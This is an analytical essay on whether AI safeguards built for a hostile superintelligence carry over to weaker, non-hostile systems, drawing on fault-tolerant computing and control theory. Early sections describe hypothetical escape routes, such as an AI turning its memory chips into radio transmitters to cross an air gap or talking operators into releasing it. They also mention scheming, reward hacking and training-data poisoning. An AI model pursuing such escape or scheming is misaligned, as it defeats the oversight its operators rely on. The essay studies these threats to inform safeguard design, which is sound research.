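# Do safeguards designed against adversarial superintelligence transfer to weaker, non-adversarial systems?

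## The assumption that safety in the worst case covers easier cases

AI safety researchers develop safeguards, which are measures to prevent harm from an AI system, such as training methods, monitors, restrictions, backups and policies. Some researchers design theirs to withstand a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at almost every task) that searches for ways to defeat them. Nobody has built such a system. Today's AI is weaker, and it can cause harm through error, through misunderstanding or because its training rewarded the wrong thing. A common assumption in the field is that a safeguard good enough for a hostile superintelligence will also be good enough for these weaker systems.

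An air gap keeps an AI's computers physically disconnected from the Internet, but it may not hold against a hostile superintelligence. *Non-adversarial principle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, mentions two ways round it. The AI might make its memory chips give off mobile-phone signals, or it might talk its operators into letting it out. A thorough builder would therefore add a Faraday cage, which blocks radio, and restrict who may talk to the machine. Suppose a hospital puts an ordinary scheduling assistant behind the same defences. The assistant will not try to send radio signals, so the defences work in that respect, but the air gap also stops it from seeing that morning's cancellations. Staff will probably carry them in on memory sticks, which brings back some of the risk that the gap removed.

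### Weaker, and not hostile

The hospital's assistant is less capable than the hostile superintelligence, and it is not adversarial. An adversarial system searches for ways to defeat its safeguards, whereas an ordinary system can fail through error, misunderstanding or bad incentives without trying to defeat them. Capability and hostility vary separately. A model of modest ability might persistently probe its restrictions, and a superintelligence might sincerely try to help but misread the request. An argument that a safeguard still works on a less capable system may therefore fail to show that it works on a non-adversarial one.

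*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for AI of roughly human ability and above. It draws a similar line between misalignment, where an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where the AI does not know that harm will follow. For example, an AI running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The paper calls the misaligned AI "an adversary", but its very broad sense of "knowingly" includes models with a learned "instinctive" bias and models that make no attempt to hide what they do. Some of the systems it counts as misaligned would never look for a way past a safeguard, and so are ordinary in the sense above.

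Their plan also doesn't depend on this assumption. Their own measures address misuse and misalignment, and they treat mistakes as outside the paper's scope. For mistakes, they rely on standard safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, which they expect to work about as well on AI errors as on human ones.

### The security mindset

Worst-case design means choosing a safeguard by how it performs under the most harmful behaviour in a stated set. This set is called the threat model in security and the uncertainty set in control engineering. AI safety took the approach largely from computer security. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm that contained a card to mail in with an address to receive the ants. A friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live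 ants to anyone he named.

Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this way of thinking to AI. In his fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), a security expert, Coral, instructs a philanthropist. Coral first calculates that a program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, random inputs arriving at a billion a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program may well find one.

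A programmer who removes every input that makes a program misbehave has protected it against accidents as well as attacks, and to that extent the guarantee carries over. But for a user with no attacker, those inputs would never have turned up, so removing them made the program no safer. The distinction is less clear in practice, because ordinary failures are not random. Coral remarks that "the optimization part" matters more than the adversary. Any process that selects hard for some result can push a system into states its designers never imagined, so training a model to score highly may produce such states even if the model isn't hostile.

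Coral then distinguishes ordinary paranoia, in which programmers imagine attacks and block them one by one, from a deeper habit of removing the assumptions that security depends on. An ordinary paranoid who worries that thieves will read the password file encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Coral would store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that the computer can check a login against but that nobody can feasibly reverse. A thief who reads the file still cannot simply log in with what it contains.

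This deeper habit is the better argument for transfer, because a design that rests on fewer assumptions has fewer ways to fail, whether or not anyone is attacking it. Yudkowsky's example is OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat any bug that might crash the machine as a critical security hole. He writes that they built an extremely robust system as a by-product. One anecdote can't establish the size of the benefit, but the mechanism is plausible because crashes also affect ordinary users.

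The dialogue also contains cases where defences against attackers made users less secure. Websites that demand a capital letter, a number and a punctuation mark reject a long, hard-to-guess phrase and accept "rA1nbow!". A login box that hides what people type, in case somebody is looking over their shoulder, leads some of them to type the password into the browser's address bar and copy it across, which may send it to the search-suggestion provider. Coral blames these on shallow defences. That may be right, but their designers were also thinking about attackers.

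### The Omnipotence Test

Yudkowsky, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), had already turned the mindset into a rule for designing AI. If an AI would cause a disaster once it knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose, then only ignorance or weakness is preventing that disaster, and its programmers should treat this as a bug now. He compares this to NASA finding that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's code and make the engines explode. Even if the next such alignment were a century off, NASA would conclude that the program had a major fault, because the failure in the odd case exposes something wrong with the general one.

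Yudkowsky applies the rule to an AI that improves itself. A plan in which programmers watch for new abilities and press a pause button works only if they react fast enough. He prefers an AI that detects a new ability itself and pauses until somebody has checked it. This safeguard should transfer to weaker systems with little trouble, because a system that improves slowly seldom triggers the pause. A related proposal, that the AI use only methods its operators have approved in advance, takes more work for a weak system, because the operators have to approve each new method even if the AI would never have misused it.

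The test comes with a ranking of defences, in which the first line is an AI that remains harmless, or fails safely, whatever knowledge or power it gains. Faraday cages and similar "adversarial" precautions are the second line. Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of planning for the worst, likens them to the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build even though they don't plan for the core to melt. In Arbital's *Niceness is the first line of defense*, he asks designers to begin as if boxes and severed Internet connections did not exist. In *AI safety mindset* (2017), he explains that he regards security that prevents a superintelligence from getting what it wants as unobtainable, and doubts that people could recognise it if they had it. He hopes instead that the design of the AI's aims and limits will hold at every level of power.

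He also allows exceptions in the other direction. In *AI safety mindset*, he concedes that the developers of a word processor that nobody uses for critical work might do better to leave an exotic bug until a customer complains. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes faults, such as memory leaks and numerical instability, that a sufficiently advanced AI would repair in itself but a less advanced one might not. A design that relies on the AI's competence could pass the Omnipotence Test and still fail in a weak system. The researcher Scott Garrabrant calls this problem robustness to scaling down.

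### Shlegeris's reasons for worst-case thinking

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) states the assumption most plainly. The post distinguishes six reasons people give for assuming the worst, which Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought people often confused with one another. He credits Mary Phuong with separating the question of when people should believe things will go badly from the question of when they should focus their efforts on worlds where things do. Neither question is about whether safeguards transfer to easier cases, and only one of the six reasons includes a claim about that.

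That reason is generality, which Shlegeris explains with an analogy to cryptography. The inventors of public-key encryption, which lets people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key, assumed an eavesdropper who reads every message. Shlegeris's imagined cryptographer concedes that there usually isn't one, but defends the assumption as convenient because the research either produces a method that works in every less pessimistic scenario or shows that people must keep eavesdroppers out by some other means. Shlegeris writes that AI researchers can reason the same way, because a solution developed under pessimistic assumptions will "generalize to easier situations", whereas one developed for an easy situation may fail in a harder one.

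The argument is sound for encryption, but only secrecy carries over. The cryptographer has already allowed for an eavesdropper who reads nothing, and the cipher works the same way whether or not anybody is listening. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Coral describes an amateur who can think of almost nothing that might go wrong with a home-made cipher except that somebody loses the password and permanently loses the data. Coral rightly takes this as a failure to think like an attacker, but losing data this way is also a real risk of encryption for people whom nobody is attacking.

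The assumption is easier to defend in Shlegeris's AI examples than in the case of a hostile superintelligence. In his examples, researchers look for alignment methods that would work without global coordination, or without interpretability tools, which are ways of reading what goes on inside a model. In both, the researchers assume they will have little help. If they get more, they can ignore it and the method works as before. Replacing a hostile superintelligence with a weak, cooperative assistant is different because it changes the system the safeguard acts on.

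In *My research methodology*, the alignment theorist Paul Christiano (2021) takes an approach much like the cryptographer's. He looks for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with the AI strategically deceiving its makers and resisting correction. He put the chance of finding one that seems to work at 25 to 50 percent. His worst case excludes failures that depend on the model being too weak, since he sees no need to align a model that cannot roughly understand what humans want. From the start, he also rejects methods that would leave their users uncompetitive.

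The other five reasons on Shlegeris's list support the assumption less. One is that closing only some routes to harm achieves very little when an AI is optimising against its overseers, because it will use the ones left open. This reason does not apply to a non-adversarial system, which does not look for open routes, so closing the most common ones may prevent most accidents.

Bad outcomes may also simply be common. Training could yield a misaligned model because most of the models it can find are misaligned, even though the training algorithm is not aimed at producing one. If half of those models were aligned, Shlegeris notes, the chance of survival would be 50 percent. By the same reasoning, any measure that raised the share of aligned models would help, even if it came with no guarantee.

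The argument from marginal impact is about which scenarios to work on, and it doesn't show that the work will help in the others. Suppose that the chance of success rises along a logistic curve, an S-shape, as safety research progresses. The slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That product is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 percent, so the same progress does about twenty-five times more good at even odds. People who think disaster unlikely then have reason to work on scenarios worse than they expect. People who think it likely should work on scenarios better than they expect, a point that Shlegeris takes from Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017).

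Ryan Greenblatt adds the planning fallacy to the list to correct for the general tendency to expect too little trouble. "Murphyjitsu", the practice of preventing many individually unlikely failures, comes closer to supporting transfer. Shlegeris imagines a terrorist who joins the team that labels an AI's training data and poisons it. He thinks this is improbable, but guesses that a hundred other scenarios are about as plausible. If a hundred scenarios each had an independent 1-in-200 chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 39 percent. Some of these failures can also happen by accident. A tired worker or a software bug can corrupt the labels, and checking a sample of them would catch both error and sabotage, while screening staff for terrorist links would miss the errors.

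### Coverage, added harm and cost

When people say that a safeguard "generalizes to easier situations", they may be making any of three claims.

Coverage is the claim that the worst-case guarantee still holds for the ordinary system. Let H(s, b) be the harm that follows when a system with behaviour b runs under safeguard s. If the designers have shown that H(s, b) ≤ h for every b in the threat model, then the bound holds for each mild behaviour in the threat model and for any average over those behaviours. This inference is valid, but it does not cover behaviours that the designers left out of the threat model, however mild.

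It is easy to overstate what a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own goal while appearing to cooperate. The headline claim was that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". The reviewers objected that this wording covers more routes to harm than the argument does. They also noted that some alignment failures do not require situational awareness, one of the abilities at issue. Examples are reward hacking, where an AI earns a high score in a way its designers did not want, and goal misgeneralisation, where a goal it learned in training leads it to behave badly in new conditions.

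Coverage does not imply no added harm, which is the claim that the safeguard creates no new failures in the ordinary system. If an assistant would have done no harm by itself but does an amount h under the safeguard, the guarantee has held even though the safeguard has made things worse. Security engineers know a similar problem. In 1926 the designers of the German Enigma cipher machine added a reflector wheel, which made the scrambling more complicated but also meant that the machine never encoded a letter as itself. Codebreakers exploited this. Yudkowsky accepts extra lines of defence only where the added complexity does not make the whole system harder to understand or easier to attack.

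A safeguard is worth using on an ordinary system if the harm it prevents outweighs its burdens, which include expense, delay, lost usefulness and demands on human attention. For a monitor, much depends on the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags as harmful. Operators who fear a single catastrophic act may accept a rate that would be far too high for a system whose errors are small and reversible. The hospital's air gap does well on coverage but looks doubtful on added harm and on whether it justifies its burdens.

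### What can count as evidence

Nobody has tested a safeguard on a hostile superintelligence, so there is no direct evidence that any safeguard would work in the worst case. There is better evidence about how protections designed for severe conditions perform in easier ones. Engineers have decades of experience running equipment designed for extreme conditions in ordinary ones. Mathematicians have proofs about faults and disturbances, which apply only where their assumptions hold. Experimenters can measure how training a model against attackers affects its everyday performance, and behavioural researchers can observe how people respond to alarms and restrictions.

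All of this applies to hostile superintelligence only by analogy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that alignment researchers adopt the layered defences and constant checks on safety-case assumptions that nuclear regulators demand, but it notes that high-reliability engineering mostly faces no adversary. The record of such engineering is therefore a better guide to rare accidents than to sabotage. Computer security does deal with adversaries, but they are human rather than superintelligent.

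Experiments on current AI models are more directly relevant, but they also don't cover the most capable systems. Shah and colleagues expect capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps, which would let developers test their safety measures as they go. They therefore do not require their approach to withstand arbitrarily capable AI, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work.

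## What a worst-case guarantee covers, shown on fault-tolerant computers

Coverage is the claim that a worst-case bound h on harm still holds for an ordinary system. It does not depend on what causes the system's behaviour. In a fault-tolerant computer, for example, a wrong message does the same damage whether an attacker or a loose wire produced it.

Four conditions must hold before anyone can rely on the bound. The ordinary system's behaviour must lie in the set the designers considered, the harm its users care about must be the harm the designers bounded, and the safeguard must work as the designers modelled it. Installing the safeguard must also leave the rest of the system unchanged, because the proof assumes a system with certain parts that fail in certain ways, and adding parts may make those assumptions false.

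Even then, h is only an upper limit. Suppose safeguard A allows 5 units of harm however the system behaves, while safeguard B allows 1 unit from an ordinary system and 100 from a hostile one. A designer who plans for the worst case would choose A. But if q is the chance that the system is hostile, B's expected harm is 1 + 99q, which is less than 5 whenever q is below about 4 percent. A's guarantee still holds for an ordinary system, but B would allow less harm from it. Engineers who design feedback controllers face the same tradeoff, but it is easiest to see in fault-tolerant computing, where the proofs are short and the numbers are small.

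### The Byzantine generals

Engineers protect flight-control computers against breakdowns by running the same program on several machines, called channels, and taking a majority vote on the results. The vote overrides one bad result as long as the good channels all started from the same input. But a broken sensor may put a borderline voltage on the wire, which some channels read as 0 and others as 1, and then working channels disagree.

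Pease, Shostak and Lamport posed and solved this problem in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* in 1980. Two years later, their paper *The Byzantine Generals Problem* restated the problem as a story. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, but some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors who may send anything to anyone. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Engineers now call a fault Byzantine, or arbitrary, when there are no limits on what the broken part may do. The marginal voltage is an example, so this worst case includes some ordinary hardware faults.

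Three generals can't guarantee that the loyal ones will act together if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports that he heard "retreat". Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and did tell Lieutenant 2 to retreat, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

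The Oral Messages algorithm solves the problem for four generals. The commander sends his order to the three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, and each follows the majority of the three values he holds. If the commander sends v and Lieutenant 3 is a traitor, Lieutenant 2 holds v from the commander, v from Lieutenant 1 and some false value from Lieutenant 3, so he chooses v. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different values x, y and z, all three lieutenants end up with the same x, y and z. They apply the same rule to these values, so they agree, though possibly on a bad order.

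To handle more traitors, the generals repeat the relaying. The simplest version, OM(0), has the commander send a value, which each lieutenant uses, or a fixed default such as "retreat" if nothing arrives. In OM(m), for m above zero, the steps are:

1. The commander sends his value to every lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant acts as commander in a run of OM(m − 1) and passes the value he received to the other lieutenants.
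3. Each lieutenant takes the majority of the values he has collected, one for each lieutenant including himself.

The algorithm takes m + 1 rounds of messages and tolerates m traitors if there are more than 3m generals. The proof builds up from the simplest version. If the commander is a traitor, at most m − 1 traitors remain among the lieutenants, and OM(m − 1) can handle that many. If he is loyal, the loyal lieutenants outnumber the traitors and his value wins the vote. Pease and his co-authors also proved that no algorithm can work with fewer generals under the same assumptions. The number of messages needed to spread a single value rises quickly, from 9 among four channels to 156 among seven, the minimum number of channels for tolerating two traitors.

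A channel can also fail in a more ordinary way, by going silent. Arbitrary faults include silence, so the four-channel guarantee covers it without further proof, as defenders of coverage say. If a lieutenant goes silent, the others record "retreat" in his place, and the two true reports outvote it. If the commander goes silent, all three lieutenants default to "retreat".

### Ordinary faults outside the set

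"Arbitrary" means that a faulty channel may send anything, but the proof limits how many channels can fail and makes assumptions about the network between them. Lamport and colleagues assume that every message sent arrives correctly, that the receiver can identify the sender, and that a channel can detect a missing message. Detecting a missing message requires a time limit and clocks that roughly agree.

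A slow network breaks these assumptions even when no machine is malicious. *XFT* (Liu, Viotti and colleagues, 2016) compares several families of protocols for keeping copies of a service consistent across machines. One family assumes that messages arrive promptly and uses digital signatures that nobody can forge. Its protocols can stay consistent even if all but one of the machines are malicious, but they may lose consistency when one working machine cannot exchange messages with the others in time. A designer who considered only how machines could misbehave would have missed the risk from network delays.

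The limit on the number of faults matters at least as much. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, point out that faults cluster around software updates and sudden changes in workload, and that machines placed close together tend to fail in similar ways. Channels that run identical software also share its bugs, so one bug can crash them all without an intruder. Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues (2009), in *UpRight Cluster Services*, concede that there may be no feasible way to tolerate a bug that lets an intruder take control of every copy of a service at once.

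Something like this seems to have happened on Sui. Sui is a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers, called validators, keep in step. Its protocol is built to withstand arbitrary faults in just under a third of them. Yu, Kokoris-Kogias and Sonnino (2026) report in *Hydrozoan* that bugs have halted the network five times despite this worst-case guarantee. Over the same period, there is no public record of a validator sending conflicting messages, as traitors do in the Byzantine generals problem. The protocol may partly explain this, since validators have little reason to attempt a lie that it would defeat.

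### Six channels against four

In *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, a report for NASA on flight-control computers, Lincoln and Rushby (1993) point out an odd consequence of the rule n > 3m. Systems with four, five or six channels all tolerate just one fault, because tolerating two takes seven channels, but each added channel is another component that can fail.

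Suppose that each channel has a 0.001 chance of a fault during a flight, independently of the others. With four to six channels, the guarantee lapses if two or more are faulty, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

which for small p is close to the number of pairs of channels times p². Four channels contain 6 pairs and six contain 15.

| Channels | Faults the guarantee allows | Chance of more faults than that |
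|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6 in a million |
| 5 | 1 | 10 in a million |
| 6 | 1 | 15 in a million |
| 7 | 2 | 0.035 in a million |

Adding two live channels as a precaution makes the system two and a half times as likely to end up in a situation its guarantee doesn't cover. Lincoln and Rushby note that the extra channels can help if they are kept on standby and the system switches to them after a fault. Adding human guards can backfire too, for different reasons.

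The 15-in-a-million figure is the chance that the guarantee stops applying. The chance that the channels disagree is lower, because many pairs of faults are mild. When Lincoln and Rushby reanalysed the Oral Messages algorithm, they found that six channels running one relay round can survive two faults if at most one of the faults is arbitrary. The classical proof treated every fault as the worst kind, so it understated how well the algorithm handles milder ones.

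### Counting milder faults separately

Philip Thambidurai and You-Keun Park had earlier proposed a hybrid fault model, which sorts faults into classes and counts each class separately. Lincoln and Rushby use the same classes but rename them because they consider words such as "malicious" unhelpful for machinery. A channel with a manifest fault sends nothing, or sends a message that every good receiver can recognise as bad, such as one that fails a checksum. A channel with a symmetric fault sends the same wrong but plausible value to every receiver. A channel with an arbitrary fault may send different values to different receivers.

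If a is the number of arbitrary faults, s the number of symmetric faults, b the number of manifest faults and m the number of relay rounds, the model's bound is

n > 2a + 2s + b + m, with m ≥ a.

A plausible wrong value adds two channels to the number required, the faulty one and a good one to cancel its vote. A manifest fault adds only the faulty channel, because the others discard its value before voting. Each relay round adds one channel, because the sender does not vote on its own message. If every fault is arbitrary, then s and b are zero, m equals a, and the bound is again n > 3a, so the hybrid design keeps the full worst-case guarantee.

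With six channels and one relay round, 2a + 2s + b can be at most 4 and a at most 1. These are the largest combinations that six channels tolerate:

| Arbitrary | Symmetric | Manifest | Total faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The formula would allow only four manifest faults in the last row, but Lincoln and Rushby prove separately that five are tolerable when no other kind is present. The classical count would allow one fault in every row.

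This changes the comparison between four channels and six, as a rough calculation shows. In one of their examples, Liu and colleagues suppose that a machine has a 0.1 percent chance of being faulty, nine-tenths of it from crashes. If every crash is manifest and all other faults are arbitrary, the hybrid guarantee no longer applies in about 1.1 cases per million with four channels, 0.10 per million with five and 0.15 per million with six. Going beyond four channels is now well worthwhile, but the sixth still does slightly more harm than good, because two arbitrary faults remain too many and six channels contain more pairs than five.

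The assumption that every crash is manifest is optimistic. A channel that crashes halfway through sending its messages has sent correct messages to some receivers and nothing to others, so Lincoln and Rushby have to count it as an arbitrary fault. Similarly, the classical analysis attributes a broken wire to one of the processors it connects, so a fairly likely and mostly harmless event counts as one of the hardest faults to survive. Lincoln and Rushby show that an engineer may instead count the receiver at the end of the wire as having a symmetric fault, which is still harder to tolerate than a manifest one.

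Relay rounds can themselves cause failures. Suppose a four-channel system has a sound sender, but two of the three receivers have symmetric faults and report the same wrong value. The remaining good receiver gets the right value directly from the sender and, without a relay round, would use it. With one relay round, it also receives the wrong value twice, and the majority vote makes it discard the right one. Lincoln and Rushby call the additional rounds "actively counterproductive" in such cases. The relay round protects against channels that send conflicting values, but here it causes a failure that a simpler design would have avoided. The four-channel guarantee still holds because it doesn't cover two faults.

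In *On reliability modelling of fault-tolerant distributed systems*, Thambidurai, Park and Trivedi (1989) derived reliability formulas for systems under the hybrid model. Lincoln and Rushby report that these analyses showed the additional tolerance makes a system more reliable under plausible assumptions. This was a good reason to tailor the design to ordinary faults, provided the tailored algorithm was correct.

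### An error in the tailored algorithm

Thambidurai and Park published Algorithm Z with a proof, but the algorithm contained an error. Lincoln and Rushby found it when they tried to verify the proof with PVS, a program that checks mathematical reasoning.

Algorithm Z follows the Oral Messages algorithm but adds an error value, E. A receiver that gets no value, or a recognisably bad one, records E and passes it on to the others. Every receiver discards the E values before taking the majority. This seems a sensible way to keep dead channels out of the vote.

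The bound appears to cover a system with five channels and one relay round in which the sender is dead and one of the four receivers has an arbitrary fault, since 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 is 4, which is less than 5. Each of the three good receivers records E and reports E to the others, while the faulty receiver sends each of them a different false value. Each good receiver then holds three Es and one false value. The vote discards the Es and selects the false value, so the three good receivers end up with three different values. Adding channels doesn't help, because the vote also discards the Es reported by the additional good receivers.

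The older algorithm, Oral Messages, handles this case correctly. The good receivers would replace the missing value with the fixed default and relay it. Each would then hold three copies of the default and one made-up value, so they would agree. The classical guarantee for five channels does not cover two faults, but the algorithm survives these two. Thambidurai and Park changed the algorithm to tolerate more ordinary faults, and that change let a dead sender and one receiver that sends made-up values defeat the system.

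Lincoln and Rushby then had trouble repairing Algorithm Z, which does not distinguish a dead channel from a good channel reporting that another is dead. They tried adding a second special value, RE, for "reported error". A receiver would discard E but count RE as a vote. This handles the five-channel case, but a faulty sender can now send E to one receiver, RE to another and a normal value to a third. The receiver that got E leaves it out of its vote while the others count it as RE, so the good receivers can disagree again. Further patches failed in other ways. They wrote convincing informal proofs for some of these incorrect versions.

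The version that finally passed the mechanical check, OMH, distinguishes an error from a report of an error. A receiver that gets nothing from the sender passes on the value "reported error", and in later rounds another channel can pass on a report of that report. Receivers discard a plain error, which means the channel they are listening to is dead, but they count reported errors as votes. After the vote, each receiver removes one layer of reporting from the result. In the five-channel example, each good receiver holds three votes for "reported error" and one invented value. The reported error wins, and removing a layer leaves a plain error, so the receivers correctly conclude that the sender is dead.

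Lamport and colleagues had warned about this kind of mistake a decade earlier, saying they knew of no area of computer science or mathematics in which informal reasoning was more likely to go wrong. Separating faults into classes increases the risk of error because the proof has more cases to cover. A design that treats every fault as arbitrary needs to distinguish only good channels from bad ones, so overlooking a type of fault cannot make it fail. OMH keeps part of this advantage by treating any fault that fits no other class as arbitrary.

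The error was in a published algorithm, and Lincoln and Rushby do not describe any accident that it caused. MAFT, the aerospace computer for which engineers first introduced hybrid fault models, apparently used a version without the flaw. For AI safeguards, the episode is evidence only that relaxing a worst-case design to suit ordinary systems may introduce a new failure, and that a proof of the original design does not protect against this unless somebody also proves the relaxed version.

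### Keeping a service right and keeping it up

A guarantee that computers will not disagree is of little use to someone who mainly worries that the service will stop. Computer scientists use "safety" or "consistency" for the agreement between computers, and "liveness" or "availability" for the continued running of the service. Designs for Byzantine faults often give up some of one to gain the other.

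Most large online services keep copies of their data on several machines, using protocols such as Paxos and Raft that tolerate crashes but assume no machine sends false messages. On a network where messages may be late, these protocols need 2t + 1 machines to tolerate t crashes, while Byzantine protocols, which are designed for the worst case, need 3t + 1 to tolerate t arbitrary faults. Liu and colleagues explain the effect for a fixed number of machines. With seven machines, Paxos can continue when three have crashed or are cut off from the others, but a standard Byzantine protocol may halt when more than two are, even if no machine sends false messages.

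Frank and colleagues calculate that if each machine independently has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, three machines running Raft stay both safe and live with probability 99.97 percent. Four machines running PBFT, a Byzantine protocol, stay live with probability 99.94 percent. PBFT is about twice as likely to halt, despite having an extra machine, because it needs three of its four machines to respond, while Raft needs two of three.

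Their figures also complicate the comparison of four channels with six. By the usual count, a fifth machine adds nothing to PBFT, which still tolerates one fault. But five machines use a larger quorum, the number that must agree before a decision counts. With four machines, any two quorums of three share at least two machines, so they share a correct one even if one machine sends false messages. With five, any two quorums of four share at least three machines, so they share a correct one even if two machines send false messages. Frank and colleagues calculate that the fifth machine makes PBFT 42 to 60 times safer. Liveness falls slightly, from 99.94 to 99.90 percent, because four machines must respond instead of three. Anyone deciding whether to buy the fifth machine would have to judge whether a safety failure or a liveness failure matters more, because the number of tolerated faults doesn't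 settle the choice.

Even the ranking of faults from mild to severe depends on which harm the system is guarding against. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), a paper on fault tolerance for infrastructure that involves AI agents, cites Basilic, a protocol that can reach agreement among n processes if n > 3t + d + 2q, where t processes are Byzantine, d are deceitful and q are benign. A benign process therefore adds twice as much to the required total as a deceitful one, whereas in Thambidurai and Park's bound a recognisably dead channel required the least extra redundancy of any fault. The rankings differ because some faults mainly threaten safety, while others mainly threaten termination, which means reaching a decision at all.

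### Many crashes and few lies

Engineers have since designed systems on the assumption that crashes are common and false messages are rare. The evidence for that assumption is fairly good. Frank and colleagues cite a 4 percent annual failure rate for ordinary server faults, and a rate of about 0.01 percent at Google for processors that silently compute wrong results. Such processors count as Byzantine even though no attacker is involved. Sui's validators restart on new software about every two weeks, and each restart looks like a crash to the other validators.

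UpRight, a system by Clement and colleagues, has two settings: u is the number of failures of any kind through which the service stays up, and r is the number of machines that can take wrong actions without making the service give wrong answers. It needs 2u + r + 1 machines. With u = 2 and r = 0, that is five, the same as an ordinary crash-tolerant system. Protecting against one wrong-acting machine among the two failures takes six, and full Byzantine protection against two takes seven. An operator can therefore start from its existing crash tolerance and add one machine for each wrong-acting machine it wants to protect against.

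The protection also uses computing power, whether or not any machine ever sends false information. When Clement and colleagues added UpRight to ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other programs, throughput on a workload of mostly reads fell 31 percent, from 15,645 to 10,823 operations a second. On a distributed file system, UpRight slowed writes by 30 percent and reads by 4 percent.

Liu and colleagues try to avoid needing additional machines. They argue that the standard Byzantine adversary is too strong, because it controls the faulty machines and can also cut working machines off from one another at will. Accidental faults seldom do both at once. Their protocol, XPaxos, uses the same 2t + 1 machines as Paxos. It stays consistent through any number of crashes and network faults if no machine sends false messages. If any do, it stays consistent as long as a majority of the machines are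 working and can communicate promptly with one another. In their tests it ran almost as fast as Paxos.

Even where nine faults in ten are crashes, the worst-case design still gives by far the best protection against disagreement between machines. Using the mix of faults described earlier, and a 0.1 percent chance that any machine is cut off, Liu and colleagues calculate how often each design with t = 1 stays consistent. Paxos reaches three nines, meaning at least 99.9 percent. XPaxos reaches five, and the Byzantine protocol reaches seven, with four machines instead of three. XPaxos always has better availability than the Byzantine protocol, so a bank could reasonably choose the Byzantine protocol for its ledger while a video company chooses XPaxos. All of these figures assume independent faults, and a bug shared between machines would invalidate the seven-nines figure.

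*Hard Shell, Reliable Core* (2025) protects only certain tasks within a protocol against arbitrary faults. *Hydrozoan* lets the operator of a blockchain choose how many faults of each kind a fixed number of validators will tolerate. It needs 3f + c + 2p + 1 validators, where f is the number of Byzantine faults, c the number of crashes and p the number of faults of either kind that it can absorb while still deciding at full speed. Tolerating one more Byzantine fault therefore takes three more validators, while tolerating one more crash takes one. If the operator of a 50-validator network prepares only for Byzantine faults, the network can survive 11 of them and decides at full speed with up to 8 validators faulty. If the operator expects mostly crashes, the same network can survive 2 Byzantine faults and 13 crashes together, and it keeps full speed with up to 15 validators faulty. Yu and colleagues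 checked their proofs by computer using Lean, a program similar to PVS.

The second setting is better for the failures Sui has recorded, but far weaker against a conspiracy of, say, five validators, which the first setting would defeat. Choosing between them requires an estimate of how likely each kind of fault is, which the worst-case guarantee does not provide.

AI systems fit awkwardly into these classes. *The Honest Quorum Problem* describes a validator that follows the protocol, responds on time and says the same thing to everyone, but endorses an invalid change because it has misjudged what the change means. Other machines cannot detect this fault, so it isn't benign in the usual sense, and the validator has broken no rule of the protocol, so it isn't deceitful either. An engineer may treat it as fully Byzantine, and the paper accepts that this may be a sound, conservative choice. But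 doing so ignores the difference between validators that all endorse the same wrong answer, which threatens safety, and validators whose wrong answers scatter, which only prevents a decision. It also doesn't reduce the number of faults. If five of seven validators run the same AI model and it misreads a document, all five are faulty, and seven validators can tolerate only two faults.

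## Feedback controllers designed for the worst case

Fault-tolerance proofs depend on how many parts are broken, but control engineers often work with a machine whose parts all work and know only roughly how it will respond. They usually use feedback. *Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) describes this as comparing a signal with its desired value and using the discrepancy to compute a correction. Engineers call the machine the plant and the device that computes the correction the controller.

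One example is the Keck telescope in Hawaii, whose ten-metre mirror consists of 36 hexagonal segments. Sensors measure how far neighbouring segments are out of line, and pistons push them back. The segments are disturbed by wind gusts, by changes in air temperature during the night, and by gravity, which pulls on the mirror from a new direction as the telescope turns. Engineers also can't model the segments and pistons exactly. These disturbances and modelling errors aren't adversarial, but an engineer can still design the controller for the worst case.

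### The small-gain condition

Doyle and his co-authors write the plant as y = (P + Δ)u + n, where u is the command, y is the response, P is the engineer's best model, Δ is the error in that model, and n is the noise. The engineer does not know Δ but assumes it belongs to an uncertainty set, which serves as the threat model.

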